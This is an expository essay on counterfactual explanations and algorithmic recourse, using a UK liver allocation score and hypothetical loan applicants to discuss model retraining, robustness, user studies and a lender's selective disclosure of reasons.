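A dispute over liver transplants in the United Kingdom shows that a prediction patients cannot change can be reasonable in principle even when the model that makes it is flawed. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, began offering many livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

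The British Liver Trust explains that the algorithm's designers had to choose whether to prioritise the sickest people, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain most from one. They chose the last. The algorithm estimates each patient's chance of being alive in five years with and without a transplant, and counts the difference as the benefit.

The five-year limit matters a great deal for younger patients. Suppose a transplant would raise a young patient's chance of surviving five years from 55 to 92 percent, and an older patient's from 35 to 80 percent. The older patient gains 45 percentage points and the younger one 37, so the older patient comes first. But if those who survive five years go on to live another 30 years in the younger patient's case and 10 in the older one's, the transplant gives the younger patient about 11 extra years after the fifth, compared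 with 4.5 for the older one. The score counts none of them. (These figures are invented.)

Seven patient organizations raised this problem in April 2025 in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people had died while waiting since the scheme began, but argued that the five-year limit, adopted because longer-term data were lacking, underestimated the benefit for younger people. They quoted a 2024 modeling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the algorithm predicted more benefit the older the patient was. Older patients not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list could have a higher predicted benefit than many younger people with severe disease.

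Lawless and colleagues say the model prevented all young patients from getting a liver, no matter how ill they were. This claim is stronger than the finding the charities quoted, which concerned many younger patients rather than all of them, and it overlooks other routes to a transplant. The British Liver Trust notes that the scheme covers only about half of donated livers, that doctors at the nearest transplant center allocate most of the others, and that children and people whose livers suddenly fail are on separate lists. A low score therefore put younger patients at a disadvantage but did not rule out a transplant.

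No advice could have helped a young patient raise this part of the score, and it would be absurd to expect patients to earn a liver by changing their features. The explanation "Had you been 20 years older, we would have offered you this liver" would reveal what was wrong with the model, even though the patient could not act on it. A search limited to changeable features would have hidden this flaw. The charities therefore asked for a review of the algorithm by independent experts, a clear public account of it, and a review of how it weighted age.

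NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and the charities mention another adjustment to correct an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, NHS Blood and Transplant was to present draft recommendations from a full review to patients on September 23, 2025. PSC Support, which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, later agreed that the scheme had to change and endorsed the recommendations that would reduce the disadvantage its members face. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would begin. He did not say whether the revised score would count years of life beyond the fifth.

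## Checking that the advice will still hold when it is followed

Even an applicant who can follow a lender's advice needs time to do it, and the advice is based on the model the lender used on the day of the denial. Suppose Ana stays with her employer and gets a $12,000 raise within a year. She now has $62,000 of income, three years in the job and $10,000 of debt, which would score 64 under the rule that denied her. But the lender has since retrained its model, which now subtracts 1.5 points for every $1,000 of debt instead of 1. Ana scores 59, and the lender denies her again.

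The fourth assumption that Barocas and colleagues identify is that the model is stable over time, is monotonic, and has only two outcomes, approval and denial. It rules out the advice failing to hold by the time someone follows it.

### How correct advice can fail

Lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' habits change. Barocas and colleagues give a recession as one possible reason for retraining. Another is the advice, since borrowers who follow it in large numbers change the data used to train the next model.

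Without monotonicity, a change in the recommended direction can hurt the applicant. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favors people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Suppose Ana's lender replaced its 4 points per year with this scale:

| Years in current job | Points | Ana's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 48 | denied |
| 3 | 4 | 44 | denied |
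| 4 | 20 | 60 | approved |
| 5 or more | 6 | 46 | denied |

"Had you been in your job two years longer, we would have approved your loan" is true under this rule. But if Ana reapplies after one year, hoping that is close enough, she will score lower than she does today. If she waits three years to be safe, she will miss the only year in which she qualifies. A notice that gave "length of employment" as a principal reason would help even less, because she couldn't tell whether she had been there too long or not long enough. The research model had the same fault, since a borrower could lose approval by paying off more debt.

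The third part of the assumption fails when "approved" means approved at a high interest rate. Suppose the lender charges 18 percent to most people who score at least 60, and 9 percent to those who score at least 75 and owe no more than $5,000. The $12,000 raise would get Ana a loan at 18 percent. If she is only willing to borrow at 9 percent, she needs different advice, such as paying off $5,000 of debt and earning $22,000 more. Barocas and colleagues warn that an applicant may not realize that the advice applies only to a high-interest loan, and may conclude that no better rate is available. The letter should state the rate, especially because the lender chose which rate to explain.

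### Building a monotonic model

Lenders can enforce monotonicity when they train a model. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested how this affects accuracy on five public credit datasets, using gradient boosting, the family of tree-based methods that includes XGBoost. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and 1 million borrowers, the constraints typically lowered AUC by less than 0.2 percent. Constraints in the wrong direction, such as forcing a higher income to raise the predicted risk, lowered it by 2.5 to 21.2 percent. The effect on calibration, how well predicted default rates match actual ones, varied more.

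A lender with plenty of data therefore has little excuse for using a model that might penalize Ana for earning too much, though it should constrain only features whose direction is clear. If the lender applies the constraint every time it retrains the model, more income will never hurt Ana's application, but $12,000 may no longer be enough.

### Making the advice a promise

A lender could honor its advice even after retraining its model. Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues the view that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, which the lender must keep even if its model has changed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* is more cautious. It suggests that a company could agree by contract to give the person the outcome they wanted if they met the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. It also mentions models "artificially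 frozen" for an individual, so that the company judges both applications with the same model.

These two arrangements can give different results. A frozen model would score Ana's whole new file, so she would pass with 64 but fail if she had also borrowed another $5,000. A contract that mentioned only her income would require the lender to approve her however much she had borrowed. Lenders would add conditions to such a contract, and Ana could break any of them without noticing and lose the promised approval.

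A promise moves the cost of retraining from the applicant to the lender. Suppose 100 people follow the lender's advice, and the new model would deny 10 of them because each has a 30 percent chance of defaulting. The lender loses $6,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a loan that someone repays, so it can expect to lose

0.3 × $6,000 − 0.7 × $1,000 = $1,100

on each of the 10, or $11,000 in total. Spread over all 100 loans, this comes to $110 each. Without the promise, 10 people would have spent a year meeting the lender's terms for nothing. The lender is in a better position to bear this risk, because it decides when to retrain and can spread the loss. In a deep recession, though, the new model might want to deny most of the 100, and the promise could become very expensive.

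The lender has a stronger objection to keeping its promise when following the advice doesn't make the applicant safer to lend to. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* points out that most methods aim only to change the model's prediction. If the lender promised Ana a loan for clearing her debt, it would have to lend to her even if she cleared it with unrecorded money from a relative. A lender that had to keep such promises would have good reason to recommend only changes that reduce risk.

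How long a lender's promise lasts matters as much as its terms. Ben's bankruptcy will leave his credit report in three years, so a one-year promise would not help him, and a lender would be reluctant to commit for three years.

One existing program, Path to Apple Card, comes close to a promise. According to Apple, it gives some declined applicants customized steps and invites those who complete them to reapply, though the invitation doesn't guarantee approval. The program is open only to people who the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, determines could meet its requirements after completing the steps, so someone in Ben's position might never hear of it.

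### Adding a safety margin

A lender that won't make promises can instead look for advice that is likely to still work after its model is retrained. Many models may fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. Advice that works under one of them may fail under another, and the lender can't be sure which one it will have next year.

ElliCE, the method developed by Turbal and colleagues, looks for the nearest file that all these models would approve. It can't check them one at a time, because there are infinitely many. For a model that is a weighted sum, it approximates the set of good weights by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centered on the trained weights, and calculates the lowest score that any model inside it would give:

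lowest score = trained model's score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

- x is the changed file.
- ε (epsilon) is how much worse than the trained model another model may fit the data and still count as nearly as good.
- H records how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their trained values. The more firmly the data settle the relevant weights, the smaller the amount subtracted.

The advice is safe across the ellipsoid if the lowest score that any model in it gives an applicant who has followed the advice still reaches the threshold. Suppose the models that fit the lender's data about equally well give between 0.9 and 1.1 points for each $1,000 of income and agree on everything else. Ana has to plan for 0.9, which means she needs an income of about $68,900, so the letter would list a raise of $18,900 instead of $12,000.

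Turbal and colleagues prove that for weighted sums the distance always grows as the lender asks for more robustness. They also tested ElliCE on neural networks by applying the formula to the last layer. They counted advice as robust only if it worked under every model in a test group. On lending data from the credit-scoring company FICO, all of ElliCE's advice still worked after retraining with different random seeds, compared with 83 percent for T:Rex, another method designed to be robust. The changes ElliCE recommended were 13 percent larger than T:Rex's. When the researchers deliberately altered the models' weights, all of ElliCE's advice still worked and none of T:Rex's did, but ElliCE's changes were 83 percent larger. On German credit data, both methods did well in every test.

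These tests cover different models of the same data. They don't show what happens when the data change, as they would after a recession, which is when Ana most needs protection. A larger ε might help, but nobody can tell her in advance whether it will be large enough.

The margin also places a burden on the applicant. Ana would have to find another $6,900 of income to protect herself against a choice that the lender will make. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to this division of the burden. They find that robust advice steers people toward the profiles most common in the data, which leaves individuals fewer options and widens disparities. They propose that lenders share the burden by taking earlier advice into account when they choose between equally good models. If two models are equally accurate, but one would give Ana 59 after her raise and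 the other 61, the lender can pick the second. This is a very small burden for the lender, and the lender should do it before asking Ana to do more than the current model requires. It can't help when every accurate model would deny her.

### When following the advice changes the model

Some advice stops working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives an example from hiring, in which applicants learn that activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, improves their chances. If many of them use tools to generate activity, it will no longer indicate programming ability. A retrained model may then give it no weight, and the people who followed the advice will have gained nothing.

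The paper proves that advice can become invalid in this way if knowing that someone acted on it helps predict their later outcome. Advice aimed at improving the outcome itself, such as actually learning to program, stays valid in a wide range of settings. The same distinction applies to Ana's debt. If many applicants hide their debts with relatives, low recorded debt will no longer indicate low risk, and the next model will give it less weight. Advice that makes people more likely to repay therefore costs a lender less to promise and is less likely to become invalid.

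### Stating what the advice depends on

A lender can also tell applicants how far they can rely on its advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant with a $4,000 bank balance whose bank advises her to raise it to $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, that a higher income won't hurt, and that the advice will still work when she is 34. The bank knows whether these assumptions are true of its model, but she doesn't.

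One proposal is an explanation card, a short text that accompanies the counterfactual. In an example based on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that any larger amount will also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, according to the card, but a change of job or in the number of dependents might alter the decision. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice.

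Günther and colleagues prove that without such additions a counterfactual can be uninformative, in the sense that it rules out nothing about how the model treats other files. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any finite number of other files, and imagine any scores for them.
2. Some continuous function gives exactly those scores and also approves the file in the counterfactual.
3. Knowing that the model approves that one file therefore excludes none of the imagined scores.

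A counterfactual becomes informative if the lender also gives a range for every feature within which the model approves everyone, or a range around the applicant's present file within which the same change would work. Adding only that more income would never hurt is not enough, because this settles the outcome only for files that differ from the counterfactual in income alone, and the chance that a randomly drawn file is one of these is zero.

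The result assumes that the recipient knows only that the model is continuous, so it is less damaging than it sounds. If Ana knew that the rule was a weighted sum, she could learn much more from the $12,000 sentence. The sentence would also be enough if she could match the approved file exactly, but people seldom can.

Ana's card could read: "Our present model will approve you if you earn at least $62,000, have been in your job for at least two years, owe no more than $10,000 and have no bankruptcy on file." She would then know that changing employers could lead to a rejection. The range is easy to state because the rule is simple. Günther and colleagues similarly used a decision tree, and software can read the ranges directly from its branches. With a more complicated model the range might be tiny, but Ana would at least learn from the card that the advice is fragile.

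Stability on these cards means that the advice still works if other features change but the model stays the same. It doesn't cover retraining, so Ana's card would also need to show how long the lender will keep the model or honor the advice. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its amended timetable, the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring apply from December 2, 2027.

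### When many people get the same advice

So far the lender has approved everyone who reaches 60. But a lender may have a fixed sum to lend, and a housing agency or a university has a fixed number of places. The score an applicant needs is then whatever the last successful applicant had, so it depends on who else applies. Suppose Ana's lender can make two loans in each round:

| | First round | Second round |
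|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 | 60 |
| Another denied applicant | 50 | 62 |
| Newcomers | 72 and 60 | 70 and 55 |
| Approved | 72 and 60 | 70 and 62 |
| Lowest approved score | 60 | 62 |

After the first round, the lender tells both denied applicants that a score of 60 would have been enough. Both follow the advice, but the other applicant happens to get a slightly larger raise, so Ana reaches 60 and is still turned away. If the other applicant had ignored the advice, Ana would have got the second loan.

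In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They varied how closely people followed the advice and how much effort they were willing to make. Across nine versions of the simulation, people who followed the advice could rarely rely on being accepted.

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated candidates who can reapply after being rejected. The simulation starts with 20 candidates. In each round, nine are accepted and ten new ones arrive. Rejected candidates may fail to make the recommended changes, delay reapplying, or give up. When the advice was to reach the latest cutoff, only about 40 percent of those who fully followed it and reapplied were accepted. The researchers instead trained software by trial and error to predict the competition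 and recommend a target score that would be high enough. They argue that advice should either be permanent or have an expiry date, so they also varied how many rounds it had to remain valid.

With targets high enough for about 95 percent of those who met them to get in, far fewer people managed to meet them. The table gives the percentage of recently rejected candidates who reapplied having made all the changes:

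| Advice must hold for | Changes easier to make | Changes harder to make |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 71% | 30% |
| 5 rounds | 45% | 25% |

Part of the drop from one round to five arises because candidates with more time can postpone reapplying, which also lowers the percentage.

In a further test, the candidates' starting files came from German credit data and synthetic records resembling it. Of the rejected candidates, 78 percent managed to follow advice based on the latest cutoff, and it worked for 43 percent of those who did. With the new method, only 40 percent managed to follow the advice, but it worked for 89 percent of them. So roughly 34 of every 100 rejected candidates got in by following the old advice, and 36 by following the new. The new advice could hardly have produced more successes, because the number of places was fixed. Its main effect was that fewer people met the target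 and were still rejected, while more fell short of it. Some of those who fell short will also have worked hard for nothing, and the 89 percent figure doesn't count them.

Applicants who can choose between several lenders might do better as a group if someone coordinated them. Suppose Ana needs a $12,000 raise to qualify at one lender and a $20,000 raise at another, while a second applicant needs $10,000 and $11,000. Both prefer the first lender, which has one loan left. The two need raises totaling $30,000 if the second applicant gets that loan, but only $23,000 if Ana does.

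Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, solved a larger version of this problem, with 200 people whom all 15 lenders had rejected and 200 places divided unevenly among those lenders. People benefited less from a match the more they had to change. On a credit dataset, the best possible matching achieved 84.1 percent of the benefit people would have had if everyone could go to the lender requiring the smallest change from them. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, it achieved 83.2 percent. Moving some places between lenders, with a penalty for each move, raised these figures to 94.8 and 93.1 percent. The figures depend on how steeply the benefit falls as the required change grows, which the researchers had to choose.

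Maximizing the total benefit tends to favor people who need only small changes. In the COMPAS test, when Khotanlou and colleagues gave more weight to the worst-off people, the smallest benefit any matched person received doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12, and the total fell by only 3.4 percent. All these results assume a central planner who assigns people to lenders and can move places between them. A public agency with several housing programs could do that, but competing banks have no central planner, and Ana's lender has little reason to send her to a rival.

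## Testing explanations on the people who receive them

Researchers who simulate applicants reapplying have to assume how many people follow the advice they get. Measuring this would require testing explanations on people, which researchers seldom do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 percent of the papers included any user tests, and about 7 percent tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

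A good test would check whether Ana understands the explanation in her letter, prefers it to another, can name a step to take, takes that step, and later gets the loan. Preference is the weakest of these measures, because she could like a letter that misleads her.

The later stages matter because people drop out at every stage. Suppose 80 percent of applicants understand a letter, 60 percent of those can name a workable step, half of those take it, and the lender then approves 70 percent of those who do. The letter has led to a loan for about 17 percent of the people who got it, but a test that stopped at understanding would have scored it at 80 percent.

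### Whether people understand the explanation

Applicants rarely hit a target exactly, so they need to know what happens if they come close. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 online participants rejected loan applications, each with a counterfactual explanation. Some participants saw one target value for each feature, such as an income of $854. Others saw a range of values that would work, such as $412 to $1,013. Participants then answered 12 questions about which changes would bring approval, how the model would judge an altered application, and which small change would be most likely to reverse an approval.

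People who saw ranges got 9.24 answers right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. Scores did not clearly differ between explanations given as tables, sentences or charts, though people with charts finished about two minutes faster than people with sentences.

Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because a range contains answers that a single value leaves out, but applicants need those answers too. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the target. Ana would make the same mistake if she reapplied with an income of $61,000. This is good evidence for giving applicants ranges, as explanation cards do.

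A lender can't find out whether a letter works by asking people if they understood it. In the same study, people who felt more confident tended to score higher, but confidence and self-rated understanding together explained only 24 percent of the variation in scores.

Warren and colleagues found a similar gap between how much explanations helped people learn and how much people liked them. Their 127 participants used an imaginary app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group saw counterfactuals (a man who had drunk 4 units would have been legal to drive after 3), another saw causes (he was over the limit because of the 4 units), and a third saw only the result. Over 80 predictions, half of them made without help, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 percent of the time, the causal group 61.4 percent and the result-only group 59.0 percent. The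 counterfactual group did better than the result-only group, but the difference between the counterfactual and causal groups was too small to be reliable. People were clearly more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the causes, and trusted the app more.

The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Participants made better predictions when asked to consider categorical features (the person's gender, or whether their stomach was full) than continuous ones such as weight. With practice, they improved only on the categorical features, whichever explanation they saw, so the explanations didn't cause this pattern.

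If the same is true of loans, Ben will grasp the effect of a bankruptcy more easily than Ana will grasp the effect of her debt, and some of the easiest facts to understand will be ones nobody can change. The study is weak evidence for this, because it covered only two categorical features and did not involve credit. But it is a reason to try a yes-or-no condition in Ana's letter, such as "an income of at least $62,000".

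Counterfactuals have no clear advantage over feature-importance lists at this stage either. VanNostrand and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on predicting whether offenders would reoffend, in which both kinds of explanation improved people's understanding about equally.

### Whether people prefer it

People generally like explanations that name an action. In a 2021 study by Singh and colleagues, 54 online workers played loan officers and ranked three explanations for each of 15 decisions, nine of them denials. One explanation gave only the counterfactual, another added a general action ("reduce your total debt"), and the third added a specific one ("pay off your car loan"). The workers ranked the explanation with the specific action first 49 percent of the time, the one with the general action 26 percent, and the counterfactual alone 25 percent.

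Advice about income was an exception. One imaginary applicant, Evan, earned $30,000 and, like Ana, needed $12,000 more. The explanations included advice to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion. Many participants found this condescending or impolite, and one pointed out that he might not be able to earn more. With the bare counterfactual, Evan would still need to earn $12,000 more, but he wouldn't be told how to do it.

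These rankings show what people would choose to send, which may differ from what they would want to receive. The small study of "even if" explanations had a similar weakness.

A lender could also ask applicants about their limits before advising them. Budde and colleagues summarize several experiments in which people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but not consistently more satisfied when the advice respected those preferences. Being asked may be enough to make a process feel fair. Letting people rule out certain changes, or set a range for them, reduced their frustration, but ranking features by priority took more mental effort. A lender that asks only one question should therefore ask what the applicant cannot change.

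In another of these experiments, people who found a recommendation reasonable were more likely to accept the automated decision. It is dangerous for a lender to aim for acceptance, because if a pleasant letter persuades Ben to accept his denial, he may never check whether the bankruptcy entry is his.

### Whether people can name a step

In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They developed seven statements for people to rate, including "The information allows me to identify at least one feasible action", and tested them with 165 online workers. Some participants used the statements to rate explanations, and others simply chose the more actionable of two explanations.

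When choosing between two explanations, people more often picked the one that named specific actions over the counterfactual. The ratings were closer. Among the 42 people who imagined being loan applicants, ratings of whether they could identify a feasible action did not differ significantly. Explanations that named actions were rated higher for breaking an action into steps and for making the reasons clear. One participant assumed that an average person would already know how to improve a credit score. Ana probably also knows, without a lender telling her, that she could ask for a raise.

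But agreeing that one could name an action is easier than naming one that works. Singh and colleagues state that their 2024 tool measures perceived actionability, and that further studies must establish how this perception relates to what people manage to do. In a stricter test, Ana would write down her plan, and the researchers would run the result through the model. If she wrote "move to a job that pays $62,000 and reapply at once", she would fail, even if she had found the letter highly actionable.

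People may also name a change they could make but reject it if it is too large. Choudhury and colleagues looked for these limits in the second session of their study, which 41 people completed. Participants chose between two ways to get an imaginary loan, such as raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 a month or borrowing $1,000 less. The interviewer then made the chosen change larger, step by step, until the participant switched to the other option or refused both. One participant would not aim for a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

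In 337 of the 369 scenarios, or 91 percent, at least one of the two options was unacceptable to the participant from the start. A lender that offers Ana two options may therefore be giving her only one she would accept, or none. The share would depend on the options offered, and these participants were refusing changes they had only imagined. Still, the finding is a strong reason to ask people about their limits before searching for advice to give them.

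In the same sessions, participants chose changes with rounded figures about half the time and changes with exact figures the other half, so Ana's lender can give her either.

### Whether the step they choose works

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), went further and checked whether people's plans would succeed. Their participants acted as career counselors for students whom a model had turned down for internships. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. A counselor could choose up to four courses over three semesters. The student was struggling to pay rent and needed to be accepted quickly.

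The model did not take the rent or the course schedule into account. In some tasks, the courses in the counterfactual fitted into two semesters, but in others they took three, although a different plan would have worked in two. The researchers compared counterfactuals with a ranked list of the three most important skills, much like the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Two further experiments compared the list with a bar chart of each skill's importance and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment had 100 or 102 participants.

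| Compared with the list | Plans accepted (list) | Semesters when the schedule conflicted (list) | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% (77.2%) | 2.90 (2.47) | 74% |
| Bar chart of importance | 81.0% (79.2%) | 2.62 (2.52) | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% (72.3%) | 2.95 (2.36) | 75% |

Participants were accepted no more often with one counterfactual than with the list. When the schedule conflicted with the counterfactual, most people followed it anyway, and roughly nine in ten of their successful plans took the full three semesters, compared with about half with the list. Three quarters of participants still preferred the counterfactual, so choosing explanations by popularity, as a lender might choose its letters, would have favored the kind that delayed more students.

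Ana could make the same mistake. Suppose she can't work more hours because she looks after a parent. The explanation "Had you earned $12,000 more" would point her toward a change she can't make, while from a list of "income" and "length of employment" she would at least learn that staying in her job helps.

The list had advantages in this experiment that it would lack in a real notice. An extra star in any skill helped, whereas real lists of reasons often contain nothing the applicant could change to get approved. Participants also did practice tasks and learned whether each plan had succeeded, which gave them some idea of how much improvement was enough. Ana gets no practice, and she could easily settle for a $5,000 raise. Upadhyay and colleagues showed that counterfactuals can lead to worse outcomes, but they designed the conflicting schedules to demonstrate this, so the experiment doesn't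 show how often it would happen in lending.

The results for two counterfactuals are the most useful to a lender. Giving people two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points. When one of the two fitted the schedule, people tended to find it and finished in 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with the list. When neither fitted, people mostly followed one of them anyway and finished later. Offering several options therefore works well if at least one suits the applicant. The experiments didn't test a list and a counterfactual together, which is what a US lender would send if it added advice to its notice.

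### People who cannot make the change

None of these studies specifically recruited people who could not change the feature in the explanation. The closest cases are the conflicting schedules, in which the recommended course came late, and the interviews in which people could refuse both options. No participant was in Ben's position, where no change would work.

Ben's letter needs a different test, because it has failed if it gets him to take a step toward approval this year. A good test would check whether he knows that the bankruptcy decided his case and when it will stop counting. It would also check whether he looks for errors in his record and avoids spending a year pursuing a raise that can't be enough. The usual questions could give the wrong result, because Ben might well rate "Had you earned $36,000 more" as clear, relevant and actionable.

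### What imaginary loans can show

Experiments with imaginary loans are good for comparing explanations because researchers can vary the explanation of a denial, hold everything else constant, and check participants' answers against the correct ones. Failures of understanding are especially informative. If participants misread a target value after receiving instructions and having a quiet half hour to study it, a worried applicant with a one-page letter will probably misread it too.

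Successful results from these studies are harder to generalize to real applicants, because a lender can't exclude those who skim its letter. Many participants in the studies passed attention checks, and the researchers dropped those who didn't. Upadhyay and colleagues excluded 71 of the 373 people who completed their three experiments, or 19 percent.

Participants also don't have to carry out the changes they choose. A participant can give Ana a 24 percent raise with one click, and the career counselors earned at most 10 cents for each plan that worked. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) likewise used a fictional lending task to test software that collects people's preferences and guides them toward a change. Such a task can show whether people manage to express their preferences, but they do so with no real job or debt at stake.

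The artificial setting could also make explanations look worse than they are. A participant who reads Ana's file knows only what is in it, while Ana knows that her manager is about to retire and that she might get the position. She may therefore be able to act on a letter that is too vague for the participant.

### What people do after a real denial

Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh did fieldwork with people who were trying to restore their credit. Fieldwork can reveal things that a survey leaves out. By following someone like Ana for months, a researcher could see whether she opens the letter, whom she asks for help, and whether she pays off the wrong debt or gives up. An experiment that measures only the final choice would miss all of this. But fieldwork alone can't show that a different letter would have changed the result, because nobody knows what the same person would have done with it.

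None of the experiments above involved people denied credit by a real lender, and none followed anyone through to a later approval. Upadhyay and colleagues described their 2025 experiments, which used imaginary students, as the first user study of whether counterfactuals are the best kind of explanation for recourse. This research therefore provides little evidence that adverse action notices achieve their main purpose for consumers, which is to help them improve their credit or correct errors. It also does not test the doubts that some analysts have expressed about the notices.

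### A trial that would settle it

A large lender could answer the question by randomly assigning each denied applicant one of three letters. All three would give the principal reasons for the denial, as the law requires. The first would add nothing, the second would add one counterfactual with its range and conditions, and the third would add several options chosen after the lender had asked what the applicant could not change.

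Before assigning letters, the lender should check whether any change each applicant can make would lead to approval. Applicants with no such change would enter a separate comparison. Half would get only the reasons for the denial, and half would also learn what they would need to qualify and when the entry that decided the outcome will stop counting.

After a week, researchers could ask applicants what the letter meant and what they planned to do. Over the next year or two, they could record disputes, changes in income and debt, new applications and approvals. With applicants' consent, they could also check credit bureau records for approvals by other lenders. Researchers should also check whether people repay, and whether following the advice made them miss a better job or left them with new debts. The lender would have to keep its model unchanged, or record every change, so that researchers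 don't blame the letter for a result caused by retraining.

The comparison must include everyone who got a letter. Suppose 1,000 people get each of two letters:

| | Reasons only | Reasons and a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Reapplied | 300 | 150 |
| Approved | 120 | 90 |
| Approved, as a share of those who reapplied | 40% | 60% |
| Approved, as a share of everyone | 12% | 9% |

The counterfactual discouraged many people from reapplying, including some who would have succeeded. A lender that looked only at people who reapplied would miss this and think the counterfactual had helped.

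Such a trial needs far more people than the online studies had. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares approved with each letter, a standard formula gives the number of people needed per letter:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 reflects a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent, the lender would need about 680 people per letter. For a rise from 10 to 12 percent, it would need about 3,800.

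Path to Apple Card would be a convenient place for a first trial because it already gives some declined applicants steps to follow, but that trial would leave out anyone like Ben. For people in his position, fewer new applications to the same lender within the year could be a good result, as long as they still dispute errors and apply to lenders that might accept them.

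## Overseeing which reasons the lender chooses to disclose

The lender decides which true statements go into Ben's or Ana's letter, and the applicant can't see which ones it left out. Barocas and colleagues find three tensions in partial disclosure. To give useful advice, the lender has to judge what is good for the applicant and learn about their private life. Choosing what to disclose gives the lender power it can use for its own benefit. Disclosing more would ease both problems, but it could reveal the model.

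### Advice that requires private information

Barocas and colleagues call the first tension an autonomy paradox. Explanations are supposed to give applicants back some control over their lives. But advice is useful only if it suits the person, and the lender knows little about Ana's private life. It can guess what is best for her, which is paternalistic, or find out by asking her or searching sources such as social media. Finding out reduces her privacy, which is part of the autonomy the explanation was meant to restore.

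Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. People share things with friends on the understanding that they are talking to friends. If lenders used public friendships to judge credit, people would have a reason to hide or change their friendships, which would damage friendship.

People often gain by sharing private facts, as they do with lawyers. Barocas and colleagues accept that an applicant overwhelmed by the full model might likewise prefer to answer personal questions and get tailored instructions. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, owes Ana no loyalty. If she says she looks after a parent and can't work more hours, the lender could stop recommending overtime or decide she is a worse risk. The comparison therefore supports sharing private facts only if something stops the lender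 from using them against her.

### The power to choose what to say

The second tension exists even if the lender asks nothing. The lender in the earlier example would charge Ana 18 percent if she earned $12,000 more, and 9 percent if she earned $22,000 more and paid off $5,000 of debt. On a $10,000 loan repaid after one year, she would pay $1,800 in interest at the first rate and $900 at the second. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could let her choose which rate to hear about, or could itself choose the one it thinks is right for her or the one that makes it the most money. If the lender chose, she couldn't tell from the letter whether it had done so for her benefit or its own.

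In the lender's defense, someone has to choose among these statements, and each is true. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows in a theoretical analysis that counterfactual explanations, by design, do not mislead the people who respond to them. This gives Ana some protection, since she will get the loan if she earns $12,000 more and nothing else changes. But she may never learn that a cheaper loan was available.

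Picking a convenient counterfactual is also the easiest way for a lender to manipulate an explanation, because it needs none of the engineering used in other methods. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes older work in which researchers built simple stand-ins for complex models that matched them closely but looked fairer. Other researchers showed that a model could treat real people in a biased way while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked unbiased. This was possible because LIME and SHAP test the model on made-up records, many of which don't resemble any real person's.

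### How counterfactuals give away the model

A lender could avoid prying by offering Ana several options, or an online tool for trying out changes, and letting her choose, but this leads to the third tension. Suppose the lender tells her that any one of these changes would have been enough: $12,000 more income, three more years in her job, or no debt and $2,000 more income. A competitor who knows that the rule is a weighted sum can work out from the first two that a year in the job counts as much as $4,000 of income, and from the first and third that $10,000 of debt cancels out $10,000 of income. Together with Ana's file, this reveals the whole rule for people without a bankruptcy.

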